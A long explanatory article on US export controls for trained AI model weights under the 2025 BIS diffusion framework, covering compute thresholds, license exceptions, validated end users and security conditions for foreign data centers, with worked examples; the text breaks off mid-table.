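# Export controls on AI model weights and security conditions for hosting them abroad

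## Model weights and the export rules that can apply to them

Export controls on AI model weights are government rules on who may send a trained AI model to another country and who may receive it. The United States issued the first of them in January 2025. Until then, the AI controls of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that regulates exports of goods with both civil and military uses, had covered the chips used to train AI. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, and set security conditions for foreign data centers that would store those weights.

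That rule, the diffusion framework for short, is no longer law. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. A later rule, in force since 19 November 2026, removed the control on weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The older export law around the framework remains in force, and any new control on weights would most likely use that law's categories.

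### What weights are, and why a copy matters

The AI models discussed here perform a very long series of multiplications and additions on an input, such as a passage of text. The weights are the numbers by which a model multiplies. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to bring the model's output closer to the training examples. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines weights as the final parameters that encode a system's learned capabilities. The program that does the arithmetic is short and fairly standard by comparison, so anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

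Model weights are expensive to produce but fit in a fairly small file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits), which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second transfers it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Developers of closed models seldom publish their parameter counts, so a trillion is only a round figure, but even a file ten times the size would take only a little over two hours.

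Most customers never hold the weights. They send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's own computers run the model and return only the answer. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, limit their number, and close the account. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer has none of these controls and cannot see what the model is doing. With some further training, the thief can also remove the refusals that the developer built in. A rival laboratory can use the copy as a starting point for its own models. The developer can cancel a stolen API password but has no way to revoke a stolen copy of the weights, which works for as long as its holder keeps it. The copy does lose value as newer models overtake it.

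A thief needs chips to use the file, but far fewer than training requires. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers of eight chips each can hold the whole terabyte with room left for working data. The diffusion framework's controls began at models trained with 10^26 operations, and an H100 performs at best about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Even at that theoretical peak, which no real training run reaches, training such a model would take about 11,700 chips running for 100 days. Sixteen chips could not serve a large public, but they could be enough for an intelligence service or a weapons program, which has far fewer users.

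### How the export regulations work

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. An exporter has to settle several questions in a particular order before shipping.

The regulations apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". These include items located in the United States and American items anywhere in the world. Published technology is generally excluded, which is part of the reason why open-weight models fall outside these controls. The regulations cover three kinds of movement: an export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the user or the use within a single foreign country. Sending a file over a network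 counts in the same way as shipping physical goods.

For years BIS advised that the EAR did not cover a cloud company renting out computing power because, in words quoted by WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the company was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore often rent time on one in a third country. The same distinction separates transmitting a copy of a model's weights from answering queries through an API.

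The next step is to classify the item. BIS gives each item on its control list an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which determines which destinations require a license. The first digit gives the broad category and the letter gives the type of item. In 3A090, the number for advanced AI chips, 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment; 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. The diffusion framework created 4E091 for weights, with 4 for computers and E for technology, so BIS legally treated a trained model as technical know-how about computers.

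For AI chips, the most important destinations are in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a legal briefing, listed 23 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China and names Macau separately alongside the group. The chip restrictions also apply to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it takes delivery. Otherwise, a Chinese firm could avoid them by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

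A license exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a license that would otherwise be required, provided the exporter meets stated conditions. The diffusion framework combined its worldwide license requirement with several exceptions. The most important one allowed exports to companies from the listed countries (the United States and 18 partners that BIS treated as lowest risk). Another allowed exports of small quantities of chips to buyers almost anywhere outside the embargoed group.

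Where no exception fits, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has announced in advance. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a license unless officials find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must persuade officials to grant one and usually fails. Case-by-case review falls between the two. Under the diffusion framework, officials would presume approval of chip exports to a middle group of countries until a country had used up its allocation, and would refuse after that, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Weights faced a presumption of denial from the start, as Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden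 Exits* (2025).

A change in license review policy can matter as much as a change in the control list. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review, which kept the license requirement but changed the odds of approval.

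These rules measure chip quantities in total processing performance (TPP), because a count of chips would treat a weak chip and a strong one alike. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100 that is about 990 × 16, or close to 16,000. The exception for small quantities covered up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, which the White House put at about 1,700 advanced chips. A buyer within that allowance could not have trained a frontier model quickly. But sixteen chips can hold a trillion-parameter model, so the buyer could have run about a hundred copies of a stolen model that size at once.

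Other controls depend on an item's intended use rather than on the item itself. An end-use control requires a license when the seller knows, or has good reason to believe, that the buyer will put the goods to a specified use. The October 2022 rules applied such a control to Chinese supercomputers. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, they covered any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, that was going into one. The November 2026 rule applied an end-use control to data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese and other D:5 companies. BIS can also tell a single company that it needs a license for particular items or customers, in what export lawyers call an is-informed letter. Such a letter takes effect without a new public rule.

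An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California lets an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa open a controlled chip design, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals, so any control on weights raises the question of which employees may access them.

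The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR furthest abroad. It covers a foreign-made item when someone made it directly with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on American equipment, even if the item contains no American parts. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* gives the legal definition of a direct product as the "immediate product" of that technology or software. BIS relies on the rule for items such as advanced AI chips. A factory in Taiwan makes most of them, but it uses American tools, so the chips are subject to American law.

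The diffusion framework extended that chain to model weights. Its regulatory text, archived as Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), treated a data center full of controlled chips as a factory and the weights as its product. If a French company trained a sufficiently powerful model in France on chips from Taiwan, the chips were subject to the EAR because of the tools used to make them, and the weights were subject to the EAR because of the chips. The same held when a foreign developer further trained or compressed existing weights. On paper, American export law thus reached nearly every frontier model trained on American-designed chips, whatever the developer's nationality, though the framework exempted many of these models through the exception for listed countries.

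### From chips to weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) began with a rule, released on 7 October 2022, that covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. The rule aimed chiefly at China's military and surveillance capabilities. Chips were a sensible place to start because they are physical objects that a few companies make and customs officers can count, and a country that lacks them has trouble training any large model. A control on weights would also have protected much less at the time, as OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022.

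Buyers and sellers then looked for ways around the rules. In October 2023 BIS added a measure of performance density to stop companies from buying larger numbers of smaller chips that together matched a restricted one. It also extended the license requirement to more than forty countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. These changes all applied to the hardware used to train or run models, so an adversary could still take the weights of a trained model instead of training its own.

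By 2024 that possibility had become central to one school of thought in Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described its strategy as keeping chips, large computing clusters and frontier weights in the physical control of the United States and trusted partners. It found the clearest statement of this strategy in a memo published that June by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The reasoning is that if chip controls work, stealing a finished model becomes the cheapest way for a shut-out state to catch up, so more effective controls make a stolen model more valuable.

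BIS gave broader reasons in its preamble to the diffusion framework, citing assessments by American intelligence agencies that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The framework rested on this forecast rather than on a record of attacks. The forecast supports controls on weights more directly than controls on chips, which mainly hinder states that want to train models at scale. A terrorist group would never train a model, and would need only a copy of the weights and a few servers.

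A license requirement does little to prevent the theft of model weights, so BIS also set conditions on how foreign sites stored them. It also warned cloud companies about customers from outside the listed countries who wanted to train a model large enough to fall under the control, because those customers could easily move the finished weights abroad.

The complaints that greeted the framework were mostly about something else. Morrison Foerster reported in January 2025 that chip and AI executives expected it to hold back development, and that European Union officials feared for their supply of chips. The control on weights nonetheless stood or fell with the rest of the rule:

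- 13 January 2025: BIS releases the diffusion framework, with compliance due from 15 May 2025 and, for some of the security conditions, from 15 January 2026, dates that the GAO, Congress's audit office, confirms.
- 13 May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it plans to rescind and replace the framework, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts, and BIS tells its officials not to enforce it.
- June 2026: the government restricts a single developer's models by letter.
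- 19 November 2026: a new BIS rule on remote access to chips takes effect and removes both ECCN 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

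## Working out whether a model's weights were controlled

The diffusion framework placed its control on weights in one new entry on the export control list, ECCN 4E091. The heading that the Bureau of Industry and Security published covers "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Parameters are all the values a model learns in training, so the entry reached the weights but not the code that runs them. Notes below the heading then took several kinds of model back out. An exporter could work through the heading and notes as four questions:

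1. Has the developer published the weights? If so, the control does not apply.
2. Did training use 10^26 operations or more? If not, the control does not apply.
3. Is the model built on a published one, with only a limited amount of training added? If so, it is exempt.
4. Did training use fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model? If so, it is exempt.

Any model left after the fourth question needed a license or a license exception before its weights could go to another country.

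### Why BIS counted operations

BIS wanted to control the most capable models and used training computation as a stand-in for capability. It argued that, for a given model design, more computation generally produces a better model. The measure is also practical because developers set a computing budget before training, so they can tell early whether a model will exceed the threshold.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had already used 10^26 operations as the threshold for giving models extra scrutiny. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a week after BIS released the framework. BIS said that companies already stored models below 10^26 all over the world and that foreign suppliers offered them too, so controlling those models would have come too late. It also said that government experts expected the next generation, at 10^26 and above, to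 make dangerous activities considerably easier.

Training computation is a less reliable measure of capability when model designs differ. BIS acknowledged in the same preamble that closed developers get more capability from the same computation because they keep some of their algorithmic advances secret. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can therefore differ considerably in capability, and a given amount produces a better model each year. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

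### Counting the operations

The count covered initial training and everything after it, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. It did not include collecting and cleaning the training data.

A technical note in the rule gives the example of a very small model with a single layer of N weights. Processing one piece of training data takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the layer to calculate how each weight should change takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes about 6 × N × D operations.

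The same formula gives a fair estimate for a whole language model if D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open model from July 2024 with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, so only those weights count toward the training operations. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company published in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion at a time. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3 has more weights than Llama 3.1 but took less than a tenth of the operations to train, so a model's size is a poor guide to which side of the threshold it falls on.

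BIS counted the operations that the mathematics requires, regardless of the hardware that performs them. It did not adjust the count for the bit length of the numbers, although it does when it measures chips in TPP. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could train on fewer chips, but the count would stay the same.

Data written by another AI model was an exception to the rule that preparing data does not count. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. BIS evidently meant to cover distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a large one. Suppose a laboratory trains a large model with 4 × 10^26 operations and does not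 publish its weights. It then trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, half of them on the large model's answers. The small model's count is more than 4.2 × 10^26, so the control covers it.

### Published models and models built on them

Under the EAR, technology generally counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Most open-weight models meet that description, though Mondaq cautioned that the answer depends on the terms of the model's license. Because published weights were excluded from the controls, a developer whose model was trained with 4 × 10^26 operations needed a license to send the weights to one company in Brazil, but not to post them publicly online.

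BIS defended excluding open-weight models for the time being. It considered the best open models less capable than the best closed ones, and knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open weights also let small research groups study safety and let small companies build products that the large developers would not, such as specialized translation tools. BIS said the government would keep monitoring the risks and could act if they grew.

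Companies often train an open model further on their own data and keep the result private. The exclusion extended to these models up to a limit, which sources report differently. The control list exempts them unless the added training exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference figure, whichever is higher. The preamble to the same rule gives the first number as 2 × 10^25, and Mondaq's summary gives 10^25 operations or 10 percent. The control list's figures are the right ones because that part of the rule changed the regulations. BIS had also posted an advance copy of the rule, and its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* states that the Federal Register version prevails wherever the two differ.

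The 25 percent applies to the number of operations needed to match the best published model, the figure in the fourth question, not to the model that the company started from. Since 25 percent of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25, the percentage only began to matter once the reference figure passed 10^26. According to the rule text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a separate condition let validated end users, the data center companies that BIS approves in advance, fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25 percent of that model's own training operations.

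### The published-model floor

Under the fourth question, the threshold for control could rise above 10^26. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was free to download, so controlling the weaker model would only burden its developer.

The floor is the number of operations it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, using the most efficient published methods. An average of widely used benchmarks determines which published model is the most advanced. The control did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations than the floor. More efficient training methods would normally lower the floor and bring closed models back under control without warning, so BIS added that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements."

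The invented figures below show how the parts fit together.

| Event | Operations needed to match the best published model | Floor | Smallest count covered | Training a company may add to a published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| A developer publishes a better model | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Researchers publish a cheaper training method | 5 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
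| A developer publishes a much better model | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 |

The control list sets the floor by comparing the operations used to train models, but many summaries describe it more simply, as a comparison of how powerful the models are. *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, states that closed models less powerful than the best open model are free of the control even above 10^26 operations. The preamble puts it much the same way. The two tests can give different answers. A closed model that took a great deal of computation to train but turned out badly could be controlled despite being weaker than an open model, while one trained with efficient secret methods could be stronger than any open model and escape the control.

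Open models kept improving, but capability alone would not have raised the floor. DeepSeek-V3 competed with the leading models of its time after training on about 3 × 10^24 operations, and its developer published a detailed account of the training. Even in January 2025, the floor could have been nearer 3 × 10^24 than the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta used for Llama 3.1. If later open developers used similarly little computation and were as open about their methods, the floor may have stayed below 10^26 through 2026, so every case would have depended on the fixed threshold. If they kept their methods secret, others would have needed more computation to match their models, and the floor would have risen faster. BIS never had to settle the question, because it had already stopped enforcing the framework.

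### Three cases

**A closed model at 4 × 10^26 operations.** A developer trains a new model from scratch and keeps the weights private. ECCN 4E091 covers the weights because the count is four times the threshold and the model isn't derived from published weights. The weights would be uncontrolled only if the floor exceeded 4 × 10^26, more than a hundred times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Fine-tuning adds to the count, and compressing the weights into a smaller file does not reduce it.

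Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, using another 2.3 × 10^25, and keeps the result private. Suppose the floor is also 9 × 10^25. The total, 1.13 × 10^26, is over the threshold. But the allowance is 2.5 × 10^25 or a quarter of the floor (here 2.25 × 10^25), whichever is higher, so the model is exempt. It would not be exempt under the preamble's numbers, which give an allowance of 2.25 × 10^25, or under the figures in Mondaq's summary. If the company had added 3 × 10^25, the control would apply under any of these versions. A company that added 3 × 10^25 to an open model of 5 × 10^25 would not need the allowance, because the total of 8 × 10^25 is below the threshold.

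Suppose a developer has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which the control covers, and another company publishes the weights of a model that beats it on the usual benchmarks. If matching the new model with published methods would take 3 × 10^26 operations, the floor rises to that figure and the closed model is no longer controlled. If it would take only 8 × 10^25, the closed model stays under control, although anyone can now download a better one. The developer could fairly argue that keeping the closed model under control defeats the purpose BIS described in the preamble, but the wording of the note is against that argument.

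### Self-classification and classification requests

For most goods, the exporter decides which entry on the control list applies and bears the risk of being wrong. That works reasonably well for the first three questions, because a developer knows whether it has published its weights, how much training it has done, and which model it started from.

The floor is much harder for a developer to work out alone, because it depends on other companies' models and on a judgment about the most efficient published methods. The note therefore gave exporters two ways to establish that a model fell below it. An exporter could classify its own model by relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. Or it could send BIS a classification request under § 748.3 of the EAR, in which the exporter describes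 the item and BIS decides which entry, if any, applies.

The first option depended on opinions that might not exist, and the note included the condition "should such opinions have been published." The BIS information page for the rule covers chip allocations and compliance dates but gives no figure for the floor. Without one, a developer above 10^26 operations that believed an open model had overtaken its own would have had little choice but to ask BIS, which would have decided a disputed technical question one company at a time. The developer would presumably have had to supply its operation count, its benchmark results and an estimate of the floor, but the rule does not name the benchmarks or explain how to average them.

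### Which models met the test

BIS did not believe that any existing model met the test when it issued the framework, Mondaq reported, but it expected the most advanced models to meet it soon. Outside estimates put the training compute of xAI's Grok 3, a closed model released in February 2025, at a few times 10^26 operations. If those estimates are right, the control would have covered at least one model by the compliance date in May.

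These figures are estimates because developers of closed models rarely publish their counts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a widely used database of AI models, explains that papers often do not report training compute, so its staff estimate it from other details. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this. One uses the number of weights and the amount of data, as in the formula above. The other uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

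The hardware method can be too imprecise to settle cases near the threshold. Suppose an outsider learns that a company ran 25,000 H100s for 90 days. At peak speed, the chips would perform 1.9 × 10^26 operations. If they averaged 50 percent of peak, the total is 9.6 × 10^25 and the weights can be exported without a license, but at 55 percent it is 1.06 × 10^26 and a license is required.

### Where the test fails

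Because BIS relied on developers to count their own operations, an undisclosed training run was the simplest way around the control. Customs officers cannot tell from a weights file how much training produced it. The Joint Research Centre's collection discusses possible checks, including comparing the two methods of estimation, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, but it treats undeclared runs as a hard problem. The foreign direct product rule added to the difficulty by extending the control to weights trained in countries where BIS has few ways to investigate.

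A fixed line also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will cross such thresholds by 2028, says its totals may be too high because the rules could discourage developers from releasing models above the line. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would lose almost no performance.

Developers can also avoid the provision on data from other models by keeping the share of such data below ten percent, or by training on model-written text that someone has already published. A more serious problem is that applying the provision requires knowing how many operations went into training the original model. A company that trains its model on a competitor's answers, collected through the competitor's API, does not know that number and has an incentive not to find out.

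The count excludes computation used after training. Many recent models work through a problem at length before answering, and an operator can often get better answers from the same weights by allowing more computation for this step. On some tasks, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations might outperform one trained with more than 10^26 that answers immediately, but only the second would need a license.

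The training behind such reasoning is harder to classify. Developers typically have the model attempt many problems, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to favor the successful ones. The adjustment clearly counts as training. Generating the attempts looks more like producing data, which BIS excluded from the compute count unless the ten percent provision applied. That provision treats earlier versions of a model as the same data-generating model, so a developer that relied heavily on this method would probably have had to count the compute used for the attempts too. BIS published no example that settles the question, which could determine whether a model close to 10^26 operations needed a license for its weights.

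## Working out who could hold the weights, and in which country

The license requirement for weights, in § 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR, covered exports, reexports and in-country transfers worldwide, including in Canada and the United Kingdom. Whether a company could hold weights under this rule depended mostly on where the company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, and less on the country where the weights would be stored.

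The requirement applied only when weights moved. A laboratory in California that kept its weights on its own servers in the United States needed no authorization from BIS, however poorly it guarded them. If it copied the same file to its own server in Ireland, the copy was an export, even though no other company received it.

### How officials would review an application

Under § 742.6(b)(14), officials would apply a presumption of denial if the end user or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the listed countries. Weights had no country allocation like the one for chips, so the presumption would apply even to a Brazilian or Indian company's first request.

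The Bureau of Industry and Security defended this strictness in the preamble, arguing that even one leak could do extreme harm and would be hard to contain.

The preamble is inconsistent about which applications BIS would presume to deny. In its overview of the control, BIS wrote that it would presume denial for every application involving weights, but it later wrote that it would presume approval for applications to send weights to the listed countries. The regulation itself presumes denial only for end users from outside the listed countries and sets no policy for other end users, which is more consistent with the later passage.

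The preamble also differs from the regulation in that it bases the presumption on the destination of the weights rather than the location of the company's headquarters. If a Singaporean company wanted to hold weights at its data center in Germany, the preamble would have given it a presumption of approval, but the regulation, which prevails, gave it a presumption of denial.

### The listed countries

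Besides the United States, the list contained Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

BIS said it chose countries whose governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. It did not publish an assessment of each country. The list left out 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, including Poland and Portugal, as well as Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and India.

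A country outside the list could have its chip allocation doubled if its government gave the United States security assurances. Those assurances did not ease the controls on weights, because the review policy and the exception for weights both referred only to the original list.

### License Exception AIA

The only license exception for weights was Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA, in § 740.27. It also covered chips, but on different terms. A company could receive chips under AIA only if it was located in a listed country and also had its headquarters there or in another listed country. For weights, § 740.27(a)(3) set these conditions:

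- The company receiving the weights, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in a listed country.
- The company was located outside Macau and Country Group D:5.
- The facility storing the weights met the security standard in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to part 748, which cover the site, its computer systems and its staff.

An American cloud company could therefore receive weights in Malaysia under AIA, but it needed another authorization for the chips to run them. An Emirati company could not receive weights under AIA, even at a data center in Paris.

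BIS said it let American companies take weights abroad because it expected developers to need copies of their models there to serve foreign customers well. A customer in Southeast Asia gets faster answers from a nearby data center than from one in Virginia, and the developer can offer that service while keeping possession of the weights.

The exception required little scrutiny of ownership beyond the ultimate parent. Companies seeking validated end user status had to pass a check for foreign ownership, control or influence linked to Macau and the D:5 countries, under paragraph 13 of the same supplement, but AIA required only paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. A company based in a listed country could in principle have received weights under the exception without anyone examining the influence of a large minority shareholder from China. The staff vetting in the security standard would have covered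 some of the same risk.

AIA also left BIS with little information. A company receiving chips had to certify how it would and would not use them, and for large orders the exporter had to send that certificate to BIS. Neither duty applied to weights. Exporters of weights had to keep records, but BIS would not automatically have learned which models were stored in which countries.

### Validated end users

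The main benefit of validated end user status was access to large numbers of chips without a separate license for each shipment. The framework divided the status into two kinds.

A universal validated end user, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered in a listed country. It needed only one authorization to build data centers anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. It had to tell BIS 180 days before any chips went to a new site and had to keep most of its computing power in the listed countries. BIS promised, "as appropriate," to decide complete applications within 30 days and to add no requirements beyond those in the published guidelines.

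A national validated end user could come from any country outside Macau and the D:5 group, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) information page for the rule. It needed a separate authorization for each country where it wanted to operate, faced a cap on its chips in each one, and had to give BIS a list of its customers. BIS could also add requirements based on the location's risks. One part of the rule required an agreement between the two governments for this status, while another provided only that BIS might seek assurances before granting it.

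In both cases the company that owned the chips had to apply. If a different company operated them, the operator needed validated status as well.

Neither validated end user status was a permit to receive weights. Supplement No. 10 listed what holders could do with controlled models, and two of its paragraphs limited training and storage.

Paragraph 7 prohibited a validated end user from training a controlled model outside the listed countries, "in whole or in part," without authorization from BIS. This ruled out splitting a training run between Texas and Malaysia. Fine-tuning was allowed within the 25 percent limit, so a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train could have received up to 10^26 more in Malaysia. A company could also have run finished models there for customers, because the paragraph did not restrict API access or computing power for inference.

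The same paragraph prohibited validated end users, along with their parents and subsidiaries, from renting out computing power in any location to train a controlled model for a customer based outside the listed countries. An American cloud company that obtained universal status to build in Malaysia therefore could not rent out its data centers in Ohio for such training either.

Paragraph 7 was a legal limit on something that national validated end users could physically have done. By the end of 2025, the cap for one company in one country was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At half of peak speed, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. BIS estimated that the caps kept such companies about a year behind the largest clusters, but a cluster at the cap could still produce a model that the weights control covered. BIS would have had to rely on reports, customer lists and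 inspections to find out whether a company had done so.

Paragraph 8 let a validated end user keep controlled weights at facilities in the listed countries. In any other country outside Macau and the D:5 group, it could keep them only at facilities that met the security standard and that a company from a listed country owned or operated. For example, an Emirati company with national status could fill its data center in Abu Dhabi with American chips, but if it both owned and ran the site, it could not store a controlled model there.

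### The warning to cloud providers

Many cloud companies would never have applied for validated status, because they operated only in the United States or other listed countries. For them, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a warning, red flag 28, to its "Know Your Customer" guidance. In export law, a red flag is a sign that a transaction may lead to a violation. An exporter that ignores one will find it hard to argue that it did not know about the violation.

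The warning applied to companies that rented out computing power to help train a controlled model for a customer with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, outside the listed countries. In the preamble, BIS gives the example of a foreign company's US subsidiary that trains a model with an American cloud provider. When the provider hands the trained weights to the subsidiary inside the United States, that is not itself an export, but the subsidiary could send them to its parent abroad in minutes. BIS warned that the provider might then have aided and abetted a violation.

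Under the guidance, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer that it had to get one. A provider without validated status could take the job if the customer said the weights would stay in the country. That made the warning much weaker than paragraph 7, under which a validated end user had to refuse the job unless BIS authorized it. The customer's answer would also have been hard to check, since a provider normally cannot track a file after delivery.

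### Employees

Without an exemption, the worldwide license requirement would have immediately caused problems inside AI laboratories, because releasing weights to an engineer from any foreign country would have been a deemed export that needed a license or an exception.

Section 742.6(a)(13) therefore exempted the "permanent regular employees" of companies from the listed countries. The EAR defines these as people hired for at least a year, along with certain long-term contractors who work only for that company. The exemption depended on the employer, so it covered a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory as well as a Canadian one. It did not cover a visiting researcher on a three-month stay or employees at the American office of an Indian company. It applied only to deemed exports and deemed reexports, which are the equivalent releases to foreign nationals in other countries. It would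 not have covered an engineer who took a copy of the weights to another country on a laptop, because that was an ordinary export.

This was probably unavoidable, since the laboratories could hardly have operated without their foreign staff. But it meant that the license requirement gave no protection against an employee willing to leak the weights. BIS left that risk to the security standard, which applied abroad but not to laboratories in the United States.

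### Weights trained abroad

The foreign direct product rule for weights, in § 734.9(l), extended the controls to models trained abroad on controlled chips. BIS had found that many foreign developers were using such chips, and it argued that their models posed the same risks as American ones. According to the preamble, further training on uncontrolled chips would not change the status of the weights.

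A foreign developer whose weights were subject to the EAR did not always need a license. Its weights fell under the same license requirement, review policy and exception as American ones. A French laboratory that trained a model in France and ran it there needed no authorization from BIS, because it had not sent the weights abroad or transferred them to anyone else. It would have needed AIA or a license to send them to another country or give a copy to another French company.

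Section 734.9(l) cited § 742.6(b)(10) for the review policy, but that paragraph covers chips. Read literally, the rule would have given a Brazilian company a presumption of approval up to Brazil's chip allocation. That limit can't be applied to weights, because it is measured in TPP and weights have none. The preamble confirms that BIS intended foreign weights to have the same policy as other 4E091 items, so the section almost certainly should have cited § 742.6(b)(14).

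### Five cases

The table assumes that the control covers the model and that nobody has published its weights.

| Case | Headquarters that count | Could AIA be used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company stores an American developer's weights at its data center in France | United States | Yes, if the site meets the security standard | The company may store and run the model, and may train controlled models there |
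| The same company stores the weights at its data center in Malaysia | United States | Yes, if the site meets the security standard | The company may store and run the model; with universal status, it may fine-tune within the limit but not train a controlled model |
| An Emirati operator wants the weights at its own data center in the UAE | United Arab Emirates | No | The exporter needs a license and faces a presumption of denial, even if the operator has national validated status |
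| A French developer trains a model in France on Nvidia chips and sends the weights to a Brazilian company | Brazil | No | The developer needs an American license and faces a presumption of denial |
| A foreign engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory opens the weights in the United States | United States (the employer) | Not needed | The employee exemption applies |

Small changes in the facts could reverse several of these results. Suppose the cloud company in the Malaysian case fine-tunes the model for a Malaysian bank. The company may answer the bank's queries from its own servers. But giving the bank a copy of the fine-tuned weights would be an in-country transfer to a company from outside the listed countries, and officials would review a license application with a presumption of denial.

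In the Emirati case, the result would change if an American company ran the data center and held the weights itself, even if the Emirati company owned the building. Paragraph 8 allowed sites that a company from a listed country either owned or operated. AIA had conditions on where the company obtaining the weights was headquartered and how secure its storage site was, but none on who owned the site. A regulator could still have asked whether the owner's staff had enough access to count as obtaining the weights too.

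The French developer could have sent the weights to its subsidiary in Brazil, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is French, provided the Brazilian site met the security standard. A French firm might reasonably have objected to American law deciding which Brazilian customers it could supply with a model trained in France, but BIS justified the rule by the American technology in the chips used to train it.

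### Whether sites in the listed countries had to be secure

The French data center in the first row depends on a point that the rule left unclear. AIA appears to require secured storage in every country, while paragraph 8 appears to require it only outside the listed ones. The preamble supports both readings:

| Part of the preamble | What BIS wrote | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the strategy | The most advanced American weights should be stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions" | Secured storage in every foreign country |
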